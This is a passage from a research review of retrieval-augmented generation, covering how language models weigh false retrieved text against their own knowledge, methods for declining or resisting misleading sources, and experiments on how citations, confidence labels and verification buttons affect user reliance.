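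The low scores for written reasoning seem to come from a fault in the test rather than in the method. Llama 3 8B scored 8.8% on TriviaQA with written reasoning and good text, while a Llama 3 8B scored 87% with the same method and true text in Huang and colleagues' original experiments. Poor choices between the closed-book answer and the answer based on the text can't explain the drop. In the new comparison, Llama answered 70% of the TriviaQA questions correctly closed-book and 88% with the text, so both answers were right on at least 58% of the questions, and it should have scored at least that much whichever answer it chose. One possible cause is that the scoring program often failed to find the final answer in the model's reasoning.

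The choice of questions also favored methods that rely on the model's own knowledge. Without seeing any text, Qwen2.5 14B could answer 82% of the questions that were paired with misleading text, but only 45% of those paired with good text. The planted falsehoods therefore mostly concerned facts the model already knew. The gains would be smaller on obscure subjects, where a false page is more likely to go unchallenged.

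The same trade-off appeared within one system when Jin and colleagues tested the method's parts. With one memory prompt instead of three, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 81% to 86% with good text but fell from 74% to 55% with misleading text. Even with the full method, 22.5% of answers on the misleading sets repeated the false answer.

The researchers also checked that the method follows the text when the user wants it to, which a method that always favored the model's memory would not do. When they instructed the models to answer strictly from the text and counted the text's answer as correct, Qwen2.5 14B's score on NQ-Swap rose from 63% with the plain prompt to 81% with the method. Accuracy on good text changed by less than four points for every model and dataset.

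### Training a model to choose

Training requires extra work once, in advance, instead of for every answer. Huang and colleagues used it to improve Llama 3 8B's written reasoning. When the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a true text and asked it to explain why the text was right. Then they told it, falsely, that the text was wrong and asked it to explain why. When the model's own answer was right, they also collected one sound and one misguided explanation. Training then made the sound explanations more likely.

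On TriviaQA, this method raised accuracy from 34% to 61% when the supplied text was false, and lowered it only from 87% to 85% when the text was true. Explanations written by GPT-4o worked slightly worse than Llama's own. GPT-4o's explanations use facts that Llama hasn't learned, so training on them teaches Llama to make claims it can't check.

*Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes TRACE, a method that uses debate only during training. The model being trained first answers each question without a text. It then answers with one, while a larger model criticizes its answers and a third model decides when to end the debate, after at most five rounds. The researchers label each question by whether the model's own knowledge, the text or both support the correct answer. Training then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong answers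 from the debate.

The training also discourages the model from stopping too soon. Without this, models sometimes chose the right source but wrote only "Consor" when the answer was "Consort of the United Kingdom".

The table shows average accuracy on three question sets, with true text first and false text second. Knowledgeable-R1 is an earlier method that trains models with reinforcement learning.

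| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 28 / 28 | 32 / 32 |
| Text in the prompt as usual | 69 / 11 | 68 / 21 |
| Astute RAG | 70 / 10 | 70 / 14 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77 / 37 | 78 / 47 |
| TRACE | 90 / 41 | 89 / 46 |

TRACE improved accuracy with both true and false text, unlike most of the methods in the August comparison. Its advantage over Knowledgeable-R1 was clearest with true text, because the two were almost equal with false text in Llama. Astute RAG didn't protect these small models against false text, which fits its designers' warning that it depends on strong reasoning and instruction-following.

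But the results with false text can't come only from better weighing of sources. After training, Qwen correctly answered 41% of the questions with false text, though it had known only 28% of the answers without a text. A text that was false throughout couldn't have supplied the extra answers. Some of the questions require several facts, and in one of the three sets only one step in the text is false, so the model could still use the true steps. The model's score also rose because it finished its answers. When the researchers left out the debate, accuracy with false text fell only to 39%, so the debate accounts for a small part of the gain.

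TRACE did less well when useful passages were mixed with distracting ones, as in many real searches. On HotpotQA, it scored below Knowledgeable-R1 with both models. The researchers also left out training questions for which neither the model nor the text gave a correct answer, so TRACE was not trained on cases where the best response is to decline.

### Declining when the passages don't settle the question

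In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues studied when a system should decline to answer. They call the context *sufficient* if the passages contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to name Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

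The system has to apply this test without knowing the correct answer, so the definition allows the passages to be wrong. A page that gives 1987 as the Marley museum's opening year is sufficient, but a page with no opening date isn't, and neither are two pages that give 1986 and 1987 with no way to decide between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

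Adding retrieved passages made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any supplied text may raise a model's confidence. When the passages lacked the information needed to answer, models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

Joren and colleagues built a system that declines to answer when the risk of error is too high. A small statistical model, fitted to earlier answers, scores that risk from two signals, whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question and how likely the language model rates its answer to be right. Declining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers, because leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly by using their own knowledge, combining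 clues or guessing.

An operator can set the limit to suit the task. A medical service, for example, might answer fewer questions to make fewer errors. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, its accuracy on those questions was more than five percentage points higher with both signals than with the model's confidence alone. For Gemma 27B, the gain exceeded ten points at the strictest settings. On a harder set of questions, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the second signal brought no gain.

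The amount of computation needed depends mainly on how the system measures confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether an answer was correct. For commercial models, they asked only for the two most likely answers and their probabilities, which takes much less computation.

This method can catch missing or contradictory evidence, but a clear falsehood usually passes both checks because false text tends to leave a model confident. The experiments used ordinary search results and supplied passages rather than planted falsehoods, so they don't measure how often this happens.

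### When every source agrees on a falsehood

Suppose a user asks about bixonimania, the invented eye disease, before anyone has exposed the hoax. The word does not appear in the model's training data, and a search returns only the two blog posts and two preprints that Osmanovic Thunström's team wrote. All four describe the same condition and give it the same cause.

There would be no disagreement for these methods to resolve. Astute RAG would put the passages in one group, with no competing answer to weigh against them. In MADAM-RAG, every agent would give the same answer, so the debate would end early. TrustMargin needs a closed-book answer that the model strongly prefers, and intent-guided decoding needs stable answers from memory. The passages would also count as sufficient to answer the question. A system might still notice the papers' absurd details, but only if the search returned those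 details.

The problem could get worse if the bixonimania hoax entered a model's training text. The passage the model generated from its training would then agree with the retrieved ones. Astute RAG treats that agreement as confirmation, although all the passages might come from the same blog post.

Information about the sources could still help. Suppose a reader gives a newly reported disease a 5% chance of being real, and each page that reports it is right 80% of the time about such claims. Agreement among four independent pages would raise the probability to 93%, but four pages written by one team would count as a single source and raise it only to 17%. The passages might be identical in both cases. A system could tell them apart only from evidence such as shared authors, publication dates, copied wording or the record of the people who published them.

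The comparison methods don't collect that evidence. Having a model rate each site first is a start, but the ratings that Ashkinaze and colleagues obtained were wrong about many established news outlets, and a new blog has no record to rate. For bixonimania, the most useful step would have been to search for the lead author and their university, since neither existed.

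## How citations and confidence labels change what users believe and check

When a system can't tell that a page is false, only the user is left to catch the error. Designers add citations so that users can compare an answer with its source, and confidence labels to show which answers need checking. But both also change how trustworthy an answer looks, even to people who don't check anything.

### Measuring reliance

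Researchers can measure over-reliance and under-reliance by recording people's answers before and after they see the model's. Suppose 100 people guess when the Marley museum opened, and 60 correctly answer 1986. They then see an overview that gives 1987, and 24 of the 60 switch to that year. The over-reliance rate is 40%. To measure under-reliance, researchers show a correct overview to people who started with a wrong year. If 10 of 40 such people keep their wrong year, the rate is 25%.

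Researchers have to count correct and wrong answers separately, because a design can make people accept more of both. If adding a link raises acceptance of correct answers from 70% to 80% but also raises acceptance of wrong answers from 50% to 60%, the link has only made people less critical. A useful design widens the gap between the two percentages.

In many experiments, researchers don't ask for a person's answer before showing them the model's, and record only whether the final answer agrees with the model's. This is simpler, but the agreement rate includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Researchers can still measure the effect of a design by assigning designs at random and comparing how often people agree with the model under each.

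Counting the links people open measures whether they check an answer, but not whether they rely on it. A person may doubt an answer and still use it without checking, or check it and be misled anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) therefore sorts earlier experiments by whether they measured skepticism, verification or reliance.

Researchers also often ask people how much they trust an answer. This is a weaker measure, because people don't have to act on their rating. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that higher trust measured in a study doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on a system more. An average rating also doesn't show whether people trusted the right answers.

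### Wrong answers beside accurate sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used correct and wrong answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw one response from a fictitious model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some responses included an explanation with supporting details, and some included three links. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity, and all led to real, relevant pages with mostly accurate information.

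The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. The wrong answers sounded more plausible, and many people would have given them without Theta. The changes from row to row are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

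Explanations made people accept more of both the correct and the wrong answers. Sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with correct ones by 6. The rise for correct answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. People still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, as most chatbots do, people accepted 77% of the wrong answers, almost as many as when it gave neither.

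If people behaved as they did in this experiment, links alone would lead to more correct final answers than links with an explanation only if the model was right less than about 57% of the time. If the model was right 90% of the time, people would end up with the correct answer 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with links and an explanation. Both figures are well below 90% because people also rejected many correct answers.

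Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. When the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people agreed with the answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, so other features of those three questions may account for some of the difference. Readers wouldn't have this clue if a fluent answer were based on a false but coherent page.

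The experiment also shows how ratings can mislead. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's rating of how well it had justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own final answers also rose, but they agreed with Theta less often. A researcher who had collected only the ratings might have concluded that sources make people more likely to accept wrong answers.

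### Random and broken links

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues tested how citations, including bad ones, affect trust in chatbot answers. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' website added zero, one or five citations to each. Some participants got links from a Google search for the text of the answer, while others got random links that had come up for earlier participants' questions.

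Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, so random citations added only about 0.13 points.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but only by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale. Their analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The study gives better evidence that people trusted relevant citations somewhat more than random ones.

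Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2024, with 4,927 Americans who broadly matched the adult population. Each participant read nine real answers from Google's AI search, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Everyone read the same wording, but one group of 785 also saw links. Participants rated whether each answer was accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

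Links raised the trust score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. For seven of the nine subjects, Li and Aral also made a version in which they replaced one valid link with a broken one (five subjects) or an irrelevant one (two subjects). Trust in these versions was only 0.02 points lower than in the versions with all valid links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

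Most participants probably never discovered the bad link. Those with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer than those without, and clicked 0.33 more times per page. Replacing a link with a bad one didn't significantly change either figure. The test was also mild, because the researchers changed only one link per answer and a broken link doesn't make the answer itself less likely to be true. A person who noticed it could reasonably have left the rating almost unchanged.

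The two experiments show that a link can make an answer look slightly better to people who haven't used the link to check it. They didn't measure over-reliance, because they didn't compare correct answers with wrong ones.

### Who opens the links

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Similarly, in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. They found that some users always checked and others never did, depending on their characteristics.

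When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but left them closed. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to open links. Most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer. Those who opened a source spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, about twice as long as those who opened nothing.

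People check sources more when someone is watching. Before their main online experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people over video as they answered questions with ChatGPT and thought aloud. These people checked the sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT supplied them, compared with 26% in the online experiment. Checking often helped, but in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

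Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over its number, which displayed the web address. Even by this loose definition, participants checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Participants shown five citations were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101) than those shown one (24 of 96).

Participants trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. The researchers explain this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, so people checked because they already had doubts. But seeing an irrelevant web address could also create doubt. The researchers can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right, because people chose what to check and rated their trust afterwards. When people had checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55 for trust,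 about the same as answers with no citations.

People describe themselves as more careful than these click counts suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The survey also counted searching the web or asking a friend as verifying, so its results don't directly contradict the low number of clicks. However, they depend on people's memory of their own habits.

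Users may trust an answer because it cites a familiar outlet, without checking the source. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the journalism magazine CJR, describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who used AI to get news. Participants scanned the citations for familiar outlets, such as CNN or the New York Times, often without opening the links. Some described trust as "a transitive property", meaning that if they could trust CNN, they could also trust an answer that cited it.

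This reasoning overlooks the possibility that the model misreported CNN. In Xu and colleagues' audit, Google's overviews were hardly more accurate in reporting what credible sites said than in reporting what other sites said. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this shortcut is, but the shortcut could explain how links raise trust even though few people open them.

### Marks and labels for confidence

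Li and Aral also tested colored marks on 817 of their participants. Green meant that Google had found similar content on the web, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange. On average, the marks lowered trust by 0.16 points, more than links had raised it. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colors.

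If about half the answers had each version, these two figures imply that showing both colors barely changed trust, and that nearly all of the fall came from answers with only orange marks. Nobody in the experiment saw green marks alone, so the evidence doesn't fully support Li and Aral's conclusion that showing a model's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low.

The marks didn't make people examine the answers more closely either. Participants who saw them spent about five seconds less on each answer than those who saw plain text. Because participants rated each answer as a whole, the experiment can't show whether they doubted the marked statements in particular. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson that did measure reliance. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance, but it also led people to reject more correct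 answers.

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it seems more precise than a color. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about possible labels for a chatbot. Some thought 85% confidence meant an 85% chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate. One thought 100% would mean that the answer matched its source completely. Another assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already verified the answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

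Users who interpret the same numerical confidence label differently may make different decisions. A user who thinks the number means the answer has already been checked has no reason to open the cited page, even if the number reflects only how well the answer matches that page.

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI regularly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a correct or wrong answer to a question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. In the wrong plant answer, the chatbot recommended daily watering and direct sunlight, although snake plants need little water and no direct sun.

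Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of five:

- a label for high or low confidence below the answer
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for sources
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

People rated correct answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale and wrong ones 3.62. By coincidence, high-confidence and low-confidence answers also scored 3.77 and 3.62. A high-confidence label raised the ratings of correct and wrong answers by about the same amount.

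The labels couldn't have helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones, because the researchers gave both kinds a mix of high and low confidence. A perfectly accurate label would be high on every correct answer and low on every wrong one. Adding the two effects suggests that such a label would widen the difference in ratings from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still small. Better calibration would make labels more useful, but only as far as people pay attention to them.

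The type of indicator made little difference. None of the five significantly changed users' initial trust compared with no indicator. Initial trust was lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had preferred them to words. Warren and colleagues suggest that the indicators were less effective for the medical question, but in their analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of confidence didn't differ significantly between topics.

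The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct, and the differences between the indicators disappeared. Trust in correct answers was almost two standard deviations higher than trust in wrong ones. A label is only a clue to whether an answer is right, so it adds little once someone knows, but users of real chatbots often never find out. The level of confidence still mattered when answers were wrong, because wrong answers with high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot more than wrong answers with low confidence.

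The small effects may also come partly from the setup. Participants had no decision to make, and each saw only one answer, in a screenshot. Because they couldn't open the sources, the experiment tested the effect of seeing source icons, not whether sources help people check answers.

### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

The tone of an answer can discourage users from checking it. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when its tone was warm. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran an experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer was that ginger can be more effective against cancer than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the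 style was more conversational.

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the checks that Liao and Sundar added. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button to verify the answer before continuing, a third could choose to click such a button, and a fourth had no check. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button.

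The group that had to click provides better evidence that checking itself lowers trust, because people who chose to click may have been more skeptical from the start. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it, a much higher share than opened links in the other experiments, perhaps because clicking a button beside an answer takes less effort than reading three web pages.

However, every answer in this experiment was false, so a button that made people doubt true health advice just as much would have produced the same result. The button also helps only if the check behind it uses better evidence than the chatbot did. A tool that searched the web for bixonimania before anyone exposed the hoax might have wrongly confirmed that the disease was real.

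### Which designs separate correct answers from wrong ones

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers some evidence that citations can help people judge the claims of a chatbot that analyzes data. The citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, they tended to rate wrong claims as less accurate with the citations than with either program code or no explanation. The researchers think the window helped more than the code because it was easier to understand. For correct claims, they found no evidence that citations did better than code.

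The table compares the designs that have evidence about wrong answers. The first two rows show how people's decisions changed compared with seeing an answer alone. The remaining rows show changes in how people rated the answer.

| Design | When the answer was correct | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Links to accurate sources | Agreement up 6 points | Agreement down 10 points |
| Explanation | Agreement up 11 points | Agreement up 5 points |
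| Window with the evidence | Rated more accurate | Rated less accurate |
| High instead of low confidence | Rated about 0.15 higher | Rated about 0.15 higher |
| Verification button, if clicked | Not tested | Rated less credible |

Links and evidence windows helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones because they let people see information that could contradict the answer. A confidence label contains no such information, so it can help only if it is accurate. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted something like the evidence window, with source excerpts next to the claims they support. That would reduce the effort of checking, which several gave as a reason for not opening links.

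Most of these results are for short answers to simple questions, and longer answers may be harder to judge. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents, found preliminary evidence that inappropriate reliance is worse when the answer is complex.

The experiments also didn't test the case in which a citation is most likely to mislead, when a false answer cites a false page that supports it. Kim and colleagues put wrong answers next to accurate sources, so a careful reader could find the error. Ding and colleagues, and Li and Aral, used random, irrelevant or broken links but didn't plant errors in the answers. If the source contained the same error as the answer, the design that best exposed errors in these experiments could make users more certain of a false answer.

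## When a sourced answer leaves the user worse off than an unsourced one

Retrieved text can correct a model's errors, but it can also introduce new ones. A citation may help the user catch an error or make the user more likely to believe it. We can estimate with simple arithmetic whether, on balance, these effects leave the user better off with a sourced answer than with an unsourced one.

### How often the text has to be right

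Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions on some subject correctly closed-book. A search then returns a text that gives the right answer to a share s of the questions and a false answer to the rest. Let k be the rate at which the model keeps a correct answer against a false text, and a the rate at which it takes a correct text over its own error. Retrieval then changes accuracy in two ways:

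errors corrected = (1 − p) · s · a

errors caused = p · (1 − s) · (1 − k)

Retrieval helps when it corrects more errors than it causes, which is true when

s > p(1 − k) / [p(1 − k) + (1 − p)a]

If a model always follows the text, k is 0 and a is 1, so the right side reduces to p. The text then has to be right more often than the model is.

In ClashEval, a test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o kept its correct answer when the retrieved text was wrong at a rate of k = 0.327, and adopted correct text when its own answer was wrong at a rate of a = 0.903. If a model with these rates can answer 84% of questions closed-book, retrieval helps only when the text is right more than 80% of the time. If it can answer only 30%, that threshold drops to 24%. With Claude Opus's rates from the same test, the thresholds are 71% and 16%, so the same search results could help one model and hurt another.

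Sources that are right less often than the break-even share can add many more errors than they correct. If a model answers 84% of 1,000 questions correctly without sources, and the text it is then given is right 70% of the time, GPT-4o's rates imply about 101 corrected errors and 170 new ones.

The formula leaves out cases where a true text spoils a correct answer, a false text leads to a correct answer by luck, or a text contains no answer. Many real searches return text with no answer, and the model may then use its own knowledge or abstain. The formula also uses one k for all false texts. ClashEval's false texts included comical errors that models easily rejected, so k would be lower, and the break-even share higher, for plausible errors.

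*A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes a similar balance for each token a model writes. The balance is a term for how far the retrieved text completes the model's knowledge, minus a term for how far the text contradicts it.

### Well-known and obscure subjects

The formula predicts that retrieval should help most on subjects where a model is least accurate without it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found this pattern in GPT-3. The researchers wrote roughly 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects. Retrieval clearly helped on obscure subjects, but GPT-3 did as well or better without it on popular ones.

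In the same data, p and s are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. The top passage contained the answer for about 63% of the questions GPT-3 could answer closed-book, but for only 31% of those it couldn't. If we use GPT-4o's values of k and a and count every passage without the answer as false, this dependence would reduce the expected gain from 11.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

Recent models show the same difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) compared answers to 250 questions in fusion science. Retrieval raised the score of Gemma 4, an openly available model, from 34.7 to about 49, but GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested two models on a subject they hardly knew, the fictional world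 of Aventuria. Without retrieval, both scored close to the minimum, and the larger model did no better than the smaller one. Every form of retrieval improved the scores by a wide margin.

Retrieval can help less on medical exams, where models already do well. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) gave five models passages from research abstracts, textbooks or two collections of online health questions and general answers. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.8% on three sets of exam questions without retrieval, and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it. On open questions, most scores changed by less than two points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of the evidence. That may be so, but when a model is already right 83% of the time, retrieval also has few errors to correct and many chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

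### Break-even shares for newer models

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, tested five models in all three conditions that the calculation needs: without text, with true text and with false text. They took 700 questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. A language model wrote a short reference article for each question, and then false versions that supported a plausible wrong option. The prompt did not warn the models that the text might be wrong. If all the text for a question is either true or false, the break-even share is

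(closed-book accuracy − accuracy with false text) ÷ (accuracy with true text − accuracy with false text)

The last column of the table applies this formula to their results.

| Model | Closed-book | True text | False text | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 54% |
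| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 73% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 76% |

Opus and Llama have similar break-even shares, Opus because it kept most of its correct answers when given false text, and Llama because it had few correct answers to lose. Without sources, Qwen answered about as many questions correctly as Opus, but it changed most of those answers when given false text. Retrieval would therefore lower Qwen's accuracy if a quarter of the texts were false.

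The break-even share for Opus is probably too low. Its closed-book score is surprisingly eight points below that of Sonnet 4, an older model from the same company. The scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in a response as the answer and may have misread some replies. If Opus's closed-book accuracy were 87%, its break-even share would be 49%. All five shares would also be higher with ordinary web pages, because these articles came from the exam questions and a true article almost guaranteed a correct answer.

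When the search could return any version of an article, about 79% of the passages were altered, although many of the alterations left the correct answer in place. Opus, DeepSeek and Llama still did much better than without retrieval, while Sonnet and Qwen did slightly worse, by 4.3 and 1.5 points.

False text written by people can do similar damage. For *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates that fact-checkers had rated, along with Reddit posts about those claims. Every system they tested judged the claims less accurately with potentially misleading posts than with no posts. People did better than the systems, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because the researchers classed a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and so picked posts that had already fooled a language model.

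Of the posts in this collection that changed GPT-4's verdict, 60% moved it toward the right one. GPT-4o judged 67% of the claims correctly without posts, and at that accuracy the break-even share is 61%. The two shares are this close partly by luck, since k and a come from other kinds of question, but the comparison shows how text that is right more often than not can still make a model less accurate.

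### From wrong answers to harm

A wrong answer does little damage if nobody believes it. The expected harm from an answer is therefore a product:

harm = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that users accept × cost of acting on one

Suppose a system that answers without sources is wrong 20% of the time and users accept 40% of its errors. They then act on a false answer 8% of the time. A system that answers from sources is wrong only 12% of the time, but users accept 80% of its errors because they come with citations, so they act on a false answer 9.6% of the time. If each false answer they act on is equally harmful, the sourced system does 20% more harm even though it is more accurate.

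The numbers in this example are invented, and no experiment has found that citations double the acceptance of errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with 78% of wrong answers given alone and 77% of those given with links and an explanation. At those rates, the grounded system would do about 40% less harm than the closed-book one. But the links in that experiment led to accurate pages, and acceptance could be much higher when the cited page repeats the error.

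If citations did double the acceptance of errors, the grounded system would need half the closed-book error rate to do equal harm. With GPT-4o's values of k and a, and closed-book accuracy of 84%, the retrieved text would have to be right 91% of the time instead of the 80% given by the break-even formula. On the obscure subject, where closed-book accuracy is 30%, the text would have to be right 66% of the time instead of 24%. The increase is larger there because a model that is usually wrong without sources does less harm if people seldom believe it.

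Counting only harm understates the value of the grounded system, because users also benefit when they accept a correct answer. Suppose they accept 70% of correct answers from the closed-book system and 90% from the grounded one. Out of 1,000 answers from each, they would accept 560 correct ones from the first and 792 from the second. The grounded system would give them 232 more correct answers and 16 more errors. They would be worse off only if an accepted error did more than 14.5 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. An error about the year a museum opened probably wouldn't do that much harm, but an error about a drug dose might.

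### What opening the source can catch

Users can catch some errors by comparing the answer with its source. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that added two figures from a text incorrectly and got $50 million, and another that invented a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the passages.

The same comparison can't reveal an error if the page gives the same wrong answer, such as 1987 for the Marley museum. To find the error, the user needs a source that didn't get the year from that page, such as the Daily Gleaner's report from May 1986.

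Opening the source can increase the number of errors a user accepts. A user who opens every link, rejects every answer the page doesn't support and believes the rest will accept every error that the page supports. Suppose a system makes 120 errors in 1,000 answers, of which 40 misreport a true page and 80 accurately repeat a false one. A trusting user who would have accepted 80% of the errors unchecked, or 96, accepts 80 after opening the links. A skeptical user who would have accepted only half, or 60, also accepts 80, because finding the false claims on the pages removes doubts that were justified.

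The assumption that people believe any page that matches the answer is too pessimistic, because an open page often contains clues about its quality. The web address may show that a clinic published the ranking that puts it first, the date may show that the article is 20 years old, and the acknowledgments may thank fictional characters, such as the crew of the Starship Enterprise.

| Check | Answer misreports a true page | Page has visible flaws | Page is false but convincing |
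|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model again | Sometimes catches it | Seldom | Seldom |
| Open the cited page | Usually | Often | Seldom |
| Open a page that copied it | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Find an independent source | Usually | Usually | Usually, if one exists |

### The case for citing sources anyway

The strongest argument for citations is that users can't trace an unsourced error. If a model answers 1987 without consulting sources, the user can't tell whether the year came from a newspaper, a travel blog or a guess, and has to check it from scratch. Google's overview at least linked to the Wikipedia page that gave both years, so anyone who opened it would have seen the conflict.

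A cited source also lets one careful reader protect many others. Almost nobody will investigate an answer, but if a thousand people receive the same false answer and one of them traces it to a bad page, the search company can remove the page and the publisher can correct it. The bixonimania reference in the *Cureus* paper, for example, gave the journal a reason to retract the paper. If the paper had repeated the claim without a reference, readers would have found the claim much harder to trace.

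This argument supports showing sources, but it doesn't justify assuming that somebody has already checked a cited answer. Ding and colleagues found that participants checked citations for only about one answer in ten. Most users therefore rely on other people to check, and if few others ask the same question, nobody may have done so.

### Searches that increase belief in false claims

An obvious way to find an independent source is to search online. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested how searching affects people's judgment of news. Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles served as the correct answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching raised the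 share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, but about Covid-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5. Separate groups, with recorded searches | +10.7 | +15.0 |

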